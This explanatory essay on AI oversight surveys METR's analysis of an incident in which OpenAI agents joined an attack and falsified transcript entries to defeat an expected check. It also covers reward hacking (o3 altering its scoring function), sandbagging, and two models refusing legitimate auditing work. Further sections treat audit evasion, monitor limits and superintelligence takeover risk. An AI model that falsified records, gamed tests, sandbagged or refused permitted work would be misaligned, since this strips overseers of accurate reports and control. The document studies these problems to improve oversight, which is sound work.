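METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and expects that others remain. However, people could not have done the work in the time available. How far to trust a conclusion depends on how the investigators reached it:

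| Conclusion | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of messages | A random sample of 100 messages | An AI agent did the tracing |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | An AI search of all transcripts | Depends on the AI's classifications |
| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries | An AI search with follow-up analysis | Missed at least one known case, so the true number is higher |
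| No agent tried to warn a person | An AI search with ten hits, of which three to six were real | A missed case would change the answer |
| Agents rarely thought about deceiving people | Several AI searches | The AI may have missed or excused cases |

People can read a single passage to confirm that something happened. But the last two conclusions are about what never or rarely happened, so they depend on AI searches that are known to miss things.

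### When the record or its reader may be unreliable

The 96 falsified transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain entries that show a different command or result from the real one. All the cases found were small, obvious tests. The investigators might have missed more thorough falsification, but they would then have expected to find some cases of intermediate sophistication, and they found none.

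*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies the economics of law enforcement to this problem. Misconduct is not worthwhile if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. Suppose cheating earns an agent 1 point and auditors check 1% of its work. If every audit of cheating detects it, any penalty above 100 points makes cheating a loss on average. Developers can set such penalties in training, so in principle even rare audits could deter every agent.

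This works only if the agent cannot predict the audits and the evidence survives. If the agent can destroy the evidence half the time, the penalty has to exceed 200 points, and if it always can, no penalty is large enough. Gans and Holden also conclude that stronger auditing makes the remaining violations better hidden. The agents at OpenAI fit this pattern, since they falsified records to defeat a check they expected, although OpenAI had never switched it on. Where agents can erase evidence, Gans and Holden recommend making concealment harder or cheating less rewarding, for instance by giving agents credit for stopping.

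The AI that reads the record may not be trustworthy either. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

### Testing AI auditors on labelled transcripts

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, responded to these doubts by measuring how many cases AI auditors miss. They used MALT, a collection that METR (2025) had published the year before. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks, and people had labelled part of it for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson gave METR's original instructions to five models: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to do the work. (METR's investigators had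 a similar problem until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters.)

Hall and Thompson compared the auditors at the point where each wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent transcripts. The best caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). All the auditors recognised one case of reward hacking in which OpenAI's o3 model changed the function that scored its program so that every submission would pass.

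The sandbagging result is less certain to carry over to real cases. Most of the examples came from models that researchers had told to do badly, and the researchers then removed those instructions from the models' written reasoning. METR's test also found that auditors need to see this reasoning to detect sandbagging well. Auditors would probably do worse with a model that left its reasons for sandbagging out of its written reasoning.

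As with the warden, false alarms pile up when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose an auditor with a false-alarm rate of 5% reads 100,000 transcripts, of which 1% contain reward hacking, and catches 98% of the cases:

| | Reward hacking | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 980 | 4,950 | 5,930 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 94,050 | 94,070 |

People would have to examine 5,930 transcripts to find 980 real cases. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a summary of the study, gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With the error rates in this example, that ratio would mean about 3% of the transcripts contained reward hacking.

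Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not good enough where it is essential to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can correct for known error rates:

share with misbehaviour = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (5.93% − 5%) / (98% − 5%), or 1%, which is correct even though most of the flags are wrong. But when misbehaviour is rare, a small change in the false-alarm rate can make the estimate badly wrong. If the auditor's false-alarm rate were 6% on new transcripts and the researchers still assumed 5%, they would calculate 2.1%, about double the true share. People therefore need to label a fresh random sample whenever the agents or their tasks change. These labels can also be wrong. METR expects an error rate of 6% in one part of MALT.

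Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model judges other models from the same company more leniently, but they have not yet settled the question. It is directly relevant to METR's use of an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI's agents.

### A model trained to answer questions about another model

METR's investigators had to trust many of their agents' answers because checking them took too long. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes an AI assistant whose answers would be easier to check. The assistant is planned by Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI systems. It would turn a question about a model into a testable criterion, produce data that meet it, and let a person confirm the result by running a program.

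For the question "when does this model sandbag?", Steinhardt's example program does the following:

1. One AI model writes 20 tasks of a given type, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
2. The model under study does each task twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without it.
3. A third model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
4. The program subtracts the average rating with the label from the average without it. A gap above 1.5 counts as sandbagging.

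The assistant looks for types of task where the gap exceeds 1.5. If it proposes one where the averages are 7.4 without the label and 5.2 with it, a person can check the gap of 2.2 by running the program again, without having to trust the assistant's explanation.

A person must judge whether the criterion fits the question, as with a formal statement in Lean. The label might confuse the model and produce a gap without any sandbagging. A model that recognised tests without the label would sandbag both times and produce no gap. An honest model would also exceed the threshold by chance on about 6% of task types if ratings vary independently with a standard deviation of 3. An assistant that searched thousands of types could report only those, so the person should repeat the test with new tasks.

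In Transluce's training plan, programs can experiment on the model under study. They can change its input, retrain it or alter its internal activity, and then measure what it does. Each program marks certain results as outputs, and the assistant learns to predict some of these outputs from the others. In the example, it would learn to predict the type of task given that the gap was above 1.5.

This is Bayesian inference, which works backwards from a result to its likely causes. Suppose 10% of task types involve cybersecurity, and the gap is above 1.5 for 40% of those and 2% of the rest. Then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.018), or 69%, of the types with a gap above 1.5 involve cybersecurity. An assistant that had learned this could search cybersecurity tasks first. Steinhardt's working hypothesis is that any well-defined question about a model can take this form.

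The training has three stages. The assistant first learns from a large collection of programs and their results, including experiments from published research papers. It then learns to find rare behaviour through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and finally to answer questions in ordinary language. Steinhardt argues that the training data "can never be 'wrong'", because running a program always gives its true output. This avoids the labelling errors in collections such as MALT, but a correct output can still come from a badly designed experiment.

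The project would succeed if someone could ask a question in plain language and receive a sensible test, along with examples that pass when that person runs the test. Transluce plans to scale up in stages, as OpenAI did from GPT-1 to GPT-4, so that it can check at each stage whether the approach is on track. When it published the plan in July 2026, it was still recruiting for the project and promised regular updates.

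Such an assistant could help investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, a question that METR's agreement with OpenAI left out. Transcripts cannot settle this, but experimenting on the model might. However, METR's investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it.

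## Whether people should be kept informed or replaced

METR's investigators depended on AI agents to read records that nobody could have read in time. In most of the other cases too, AI evaluators were faster than people and often more accurate. Human overseers add little if they only click "approve". To contribute more, they must understand the work well enough to notice a problem and have the power to stop it.

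### The case for replacing people

When a person and an AI evaluator disagree, letting the person decide improves accuracy only if the person is right in most of those disagreements. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, the evaluator is right 95% of the time, the person is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the person is right on 3.75% of items, and only the evaluator is right on 23.75%. The person is therefore right in 3.75 / (3.75 + 23.75), or about 14%, of their disagreements. With an evaluator that is right 99% of the time, the figure falls to about 3%. An organisation that gave this person the last word on everything would get less accurate verdicts and have to pay for the extra review.

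Experiments on human–AI teams mostly support this reasoning. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The teams did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

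When people outperformed the AI system, the two together usually did better than either alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the AI system 73%, and the team 90%. When the AI system was better, adding people usually lowered performance. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the team 69%. Teams also lost more on tasks that required a decision than on tasks that required creating something, and an overseer's work consists mostly of decisions.

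These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and in nearly all of them a person saw the AI system's output and then made the final decision. They provide little evidence about other arrangements, such as routing, which later studies tested. Routing improved Google DeepMind's fact-checks, where people were better than the AI rater on the uncertain sentences. That result is consistent with the meta-analysis. On other tasks, routing added less than a point. On current evidence, adding a person to every decision will usually lower accuracy where the AI evaluator is clearly better, and the exceptions are hard to predict.

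### What people add

People should be judged on more than their accuracy on questions with known answers. One reason to keep them is that they make different mistakes from AI systems, as the studies of routing confirmed. Suppose an AI evaluator misses 10% of serious faults. Adding a second copy that misses the same faults leaves the share missed at 10%. Adding a person who catches only half of all faults, but whose misses are independent of the evaluator's, reduces it to 5%.

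Nobody has found a way to make much use of this difference, but most attempts used a router to choose between two verdicts. An organisation can instead look more closely whenever either the person or the evaluator flags a fault. This catches more faults but also raises more false alarms, so it makes sense mainly where missing a fault would be very serious. It also requires people to judge before they see the evaluator's verdict, because the difference shrinks when people see the AI system's answer and adopt it.

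AI evaluators may also share the faults of the systems they judge, especially when both come from the same underlying model, as they did with OpenAI's code reviewer and METR's analyst. A shared aim would be worse than a shared blind spot. If training had led a family of models to conceal misconduct, extra evaluators from that family would add little protection.

Defenders of AI evaluators reply that people share misconceptions too, and that a developer can get independence more cheaply from another company's model. Mechanical checkers provide independence wherever someone can state exactly what needs proving. For other tasks, the case for using another company's model is weaker, because companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. In code review, mixing models did no better than using the same one repeatedly. People may not be independent either, because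 many now consult the same models before giving an opinion. An organisation has to measure how often any evaluators it combines make the same mistake.

Another argument for keeping people informed is that what people want is partly for them to decide. Expert knowledge can't settle how much privacy a city should give up for safer streets, for example. The best objection is that a capable model could predict what people would say after long reflection, and do so more consistently than they could themselves. That may well become true, but predictions have to be checked against people's real answers, which change as people learn and argue. Even an accurate prediction would lack the authority of people's own decision, just as a forecast that has been right about every past election doesn't replace the vote. This argument gives people a claim to decide what an AI system should aim for, but no special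 claim to decide whether a proof is valid.

Finally, when an AI system does harm, someone must be answerable. Responsibility can also make people more careful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that in a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when it is wrong.

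Holding people answerable can also be unfair. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A company can be legally liable for its products without anyone reading each output, so liability alone does not require a human reviewer. But the company still needs somebody who can explain what went wrong and correct it. It is reasonable to hold people answerable for that, provided they had the time, knowledge and authority to do it.

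### Reviewers in name only

A reviewer without these conditions can make a system less safe by giving false assurance. Suppose an AI evaluator misses 10% of harmful actions, and a company assumes that its human reviewers catch 80% of the rest. It calculates that 2% get through. If the reviewers refuse only 13.6%, the rate among testers who saw a dangerous command in Anthropic's study, then 8.6% get through, assuming the evaluator's and reviewers' errors are independent. The company may have skipped other safeguards because it thought 2% was good enough.

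This objection applies more to human review that nobody tests than to human review in general. The company could have discovered its mistake by planting a few harmful requests and checking whether reviewers caught them. If it then found no affordable way to make the reviewers more alert, it would do better to drop the review and say so than to keep it for appearances.

### How overseeing may wear people down

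Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem grows with time because overseeing AI agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. They start from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators of industrial machines get less practice as the machines do more, yet still have to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most.

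Oversight is especially hard for users of AI agents, who must judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe while trying to finish their own task. They need to keep track of the agent's plan, tools and earlier actions, which appear faster than anyone can read them. Approval fatigue makes this worse. Mitchell and colleagues point out that rules for human oversight list what overseers must do but barely address whether anyone could do it.

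Their evidence comes from several kinds of study. Experienced developers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts by treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also become less engaged with the code, and then struggle to find and fix even simple problems. Other users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. In an experiment on essay writing, people who used a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, though this does not show that they would miss an agent's errors.

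Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) provide better evidence of cause and effect. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. On average, they did not save a significant amount of time. The experiments show that AI can prevent people from acquiring the skills they need as overseers, but not that experts lose skills they already have, which is harder to establish. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call for more research on this in real deployments.

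They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer approves plans that are confident and easy to skim. If developers treat these approvals as evidence of success and train on them, the next agent produces more such plans, which further discourage scrutiny. This is a form of reward hacking that exploits the overseer's fatigue. An agent that could predict which parts of its work nobody reads could also leave its failures there.

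### Remedies in design and in the workplace

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and the organisations that use agents to share the work of keeping overseers alert. Their proposals fall into six groups:

| Remedy | Who would act | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Developers | Overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind |
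| Fewer and better decisions | Developers | The agent presents a finished piece of work as one batch, and software checks whatever needs no judgement |
| Monitoring the oversight | Both | Planted errors test whether overseers notice, and logs show whether they review faster while approving as much as before |
| Training | Organisations | Overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI |
| Workload | Organisations | Breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks |
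| Roles | Organisations | Overseers have the right expertise, gain nothing from approving, and have no targets for volume |

The evidence for these remedies varies. Recording a view first has some direct support. In the DeepFact experiment, specialists who judged claims before seeing an AI agent's verdict seldom gave up a correct answer. Planted errors are useful because they measure what the overseer catches, whereas a fall in review time could also mean the overseer has become more skilled. But a few planted errors give only a rough measure. An overseer who catches 14 out of 20 (70%) could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 48% to 86%.

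Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. Overseers who know they are being timed can leave a request open for a minute without reading it. Users also tend to dislike designs that make them rely less on AI, so a company that adopts them may lose customers to one that doesn't.

The remedies take time, which overseers already lack. Asking someone to write down their own view before deciding on each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot would make approval fatigue worse, but it would be easy for the three requests that still reached a user after Auto-review. The proposals therefore work best with AI evaluators that reduce the number of human decisions, provided the evaluators refer the right ones to people.

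Critics may expect people to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Critics may also argue that better-aligned models will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that developers align models partly by training on human preferences, and people often prefer the fluent and agreeable outputs that lead them to check less. This tendency is a good reason to distrust approval ratings, but the argument is weaker for training that relies on tests or formal proofs.

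### Comprehension audits

None of these remedies sets a minimum level of understanding. *Comprehension Audits*, which Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield published in October 2026, proposes a test for companies that use AI to do AI research. Outside auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research, and if those people could not explain it, the company would have to stop work on it.

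The proposal responds to how quickly such companies are handing research over to AI. Anthropic reported that as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. The person could do both without understanding the result.

Bodkin and colleagues also studied code changes in 2,135 public repositories for AI development. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the 2024 rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Reviewers need not have become careless, since writing the same number of comments on almost three times as much code would produce a similar fall. AI reviewers may also have made some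 human comments unnecessary by raising the same points first.

An audit would work like this:

1. Auditors with expert knowledge join the company for an extended period. They learn its systems and follow its code, experiments and planned releases.
2. They select a contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team that produces far more code with fewer review comments.
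3. They study the contribution before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
4. The people who directed the work and accepted its results answer questions for up to about 90 minutes, as in a thesis defence. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers.
5. The auditors grade the team as a whole. For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer.
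6. They write a report, and the team can appeal to a review board. Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

The team must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and why they made the main decisions, but good familiarity with the findings and analysis is enough. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what experts generally understand.

A team with minor gaps can pass and receive only optional recommendations. Many minor gaps, or a failure in a noncritical part, lead to a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement. A failing grade stops that line of automated research and the release, even for internal use, of any system that depends on it, until the team demonstrates that it understands the work. Missing the deadline for the meeting has the same effect until the meeting takes place. Repeated failures, or one that affects a critical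 system, can also suspend the whole unit's right to release anything and force it to withdraw earlier releases.

The proposal gives an invented example of a program that runs many versions of an experiment and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Coding agents wrote about 70% of the program. The team explains the design well and says that the program excludes runs that stop early. When an auditor asks to see where the code does this, a team member finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be chosen as the best. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, although every change had passed its tests and a review.

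In a second invented example, an engineer gets a strange test result, reruns the test and reports only the second run. The engineer can describe the possible causes and the reasons for moving on, but admits that nothing justifies excluding the first run. The team passes, with recommendations, because the audit tests whether people understand their work, not whether they did it well. A pass is therefore no evidence that the research is correct or safe.

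### What the audits would cost and could miss

Auditors can check only a sample. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The proposal calculates how many audits a company would need:

| Contributions that would fail | For a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
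| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours between them, and the company's staff about 150 hours. These figures exclude the time to train the auditors and arrange their access. This is little time for a company developing frontier AI. Delayed releases would be the larger burden if teams often failed.

The method is much better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than a rare but serious lapse. If only 1% of contributions would fail, 22 random audits would find at least one about 20% of the time. The warning signs might improve these odds, but nobody has shown that they predict failures. In the first example, the audit also depended on an auditor asking the right follow-up question, so two auditors might grade the same team differently. The pilot would test this by having two auditors grade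 separately, with a target of 90% agreement.

No company has tried the audits yet. Few people have both the expertise and the independence to carry them out, and auditors who rely on a company for income or access have a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that regulators or accrediting bodies should supervise the auditors, and that the law should eventually require the audits.

A deeper objection is that the rule would limit research to the speed at which people can understand it. That is its purpose, but a company that accepted the limit could fall behind one that didn't, and would then be under pressure to weaken the standard. The objection is stronger if AI review proves more reliable than human understanding. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this for AI systems that build their successors, and that the burden of proof lies with those who want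 to proceed without people. The mathematicians who want understanding as well as proofs have a similar aim, but a machine can at least confirm their results, and no such checker exists for a new training method.

### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act already requires some understanding from overseers, though it applies to a different set of systems. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Their developers must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

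- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it

How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

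These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The "Digital Omnibus" amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

Article 14 describes the conditions for good oversight quite well, but *Comprehension Audits* notes that it does not specify how much an overseer must understand or what minimum share of errors they must catch. Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little by itself, since warnings in the Google DeepMind study did not stop raters from following wrong verdicts. A developer could satisfy the article's wording with a warning and a stop button, without testing whether the overseer notices when to press it. Planting an error would test this. The AI systems that write and review code inside AI companies would not normally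 count as high-risk, so the article does not address the loss of understanding that the audits are meant to detect.

### Whether human judgement can guide superintelligence

All these measures assume that people can still understand the important parts of the work. Researchers disagree about whether oversight based on human judgement could guide a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at almost everything. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute debate about this in August 2026 between Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI safety via debate, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the field's methods. Yudkowsky opened by saying that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align a superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

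Yudkowsky and others make the general argument in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They expect a superintelligence to pursue its own goals, very probably the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if researchers build one with anything like current methods.

On this view, the most serious difficulty for oversight is testing. Researchers can try a method only on systems too weak to defeat it, and they might not get a second attempt once a system is strong enough to do so. They may also have little time to learn from systems near the human level. Bensinger and colleagues point out that in Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one. Debate between two AI systems would not avoid the problem, because a debater that plans how to win may consider options beyond arguing well, such as taking control of the computer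 that records the verdict.

Irving accepts much of this. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, he said that none of the methods now in use is certain to work at scale, and that now is the right time to slow AI development. He describes the leading companies' plan as training models to have good character, letting them help supervise their successors, and watching them closely. He thinks the plan could work but sees no strong argument that it will.

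The more optimistic view is that a model trained on good behaviour will generalise that behaviour as it is scaled up. Irving recalls Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, sketching this idea on a blackboard in about 2018. The best argument for it is that more capable models are also better at understanding what people mean. Irving is less confident, partly because of an experience at DeepMind in about 2022. Researchers there had trained a model called Sparrow to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but when they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Today's models generalise better but still make such mistakes, and all the evidence comes from systems at or below the human level.

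In debate, people have to judge only the small claims that remain at the end, so the case for human-based oversight does not require them to understand everything a superintelligence does. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) comes from a group at the UK government's AI Security Institute that included Irving. It argues that debate would solve "outer alignment", the problem of rewarding a system for what people really want, if training explores the possible arguments well enough, someone solves the problem of obfuscated arguments, and the human input is good. If people are right about most ordinary questions, a debate method could also warn them when it has led them to questions unlike any they usually get right.

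Obfuscated arguments remain the main known obstacle, and prover–estimator debate removes it only for claims with stable arguments. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes had found and fixed several other flaws in debates between people before getting stuck on this one. Recent experiments have seldom run into the problem, but Irving has written that they were too underpowered to detect it. He added in the interview that current models become less accurate after a few turns of debate, whereas people can debate for hours. A superintelligence would presumably not have this weakness, so today's experiments may provide little evidence about how it would debate.

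Resolution, the research organisation that Irving co-founded in 2026, is trying to study such obstacles before they appear in practice. AI companies mostly experiment on their most capable models, since those are the closest available to future systems. Resolution plans to add small experiments, designed to reproduce one expected problem, and mathematical models of systems much stronger than today's. Ideally, it would prove that one training method fails where another succeeds, and companies could then test the better one at full scale. Yudkowsky's side can reply that a proof about a simplified model holds only if the real system fits its assumptions, and that a superintelligence would be good at finding where it doesn't.

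Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports the views of Christiano, who co-invented debate and iterated amplification and recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will work out a solution themselves during the rapid progress that leads to superintelligence.

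On this plan, human-based oversight would only have to work until AI systems can do better alignment research than people, not all the way to superintelligence. This is a much easier target, but people would still have to judge whether the proposed solution is sound, and a wrong one might look convincing. The AI systems that produce and check the solution would also need to be trustworthy already. Irving says that a perfect future model could probably supervise the training of all its predecessors, but those predecessors have to be trained before it exists.

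The plan also takes time, and Christiano doubts there will be enough. In November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise, he argues, a company that saw its models going wrong could not safely stop, because someone who had stolen them might continue developing them.
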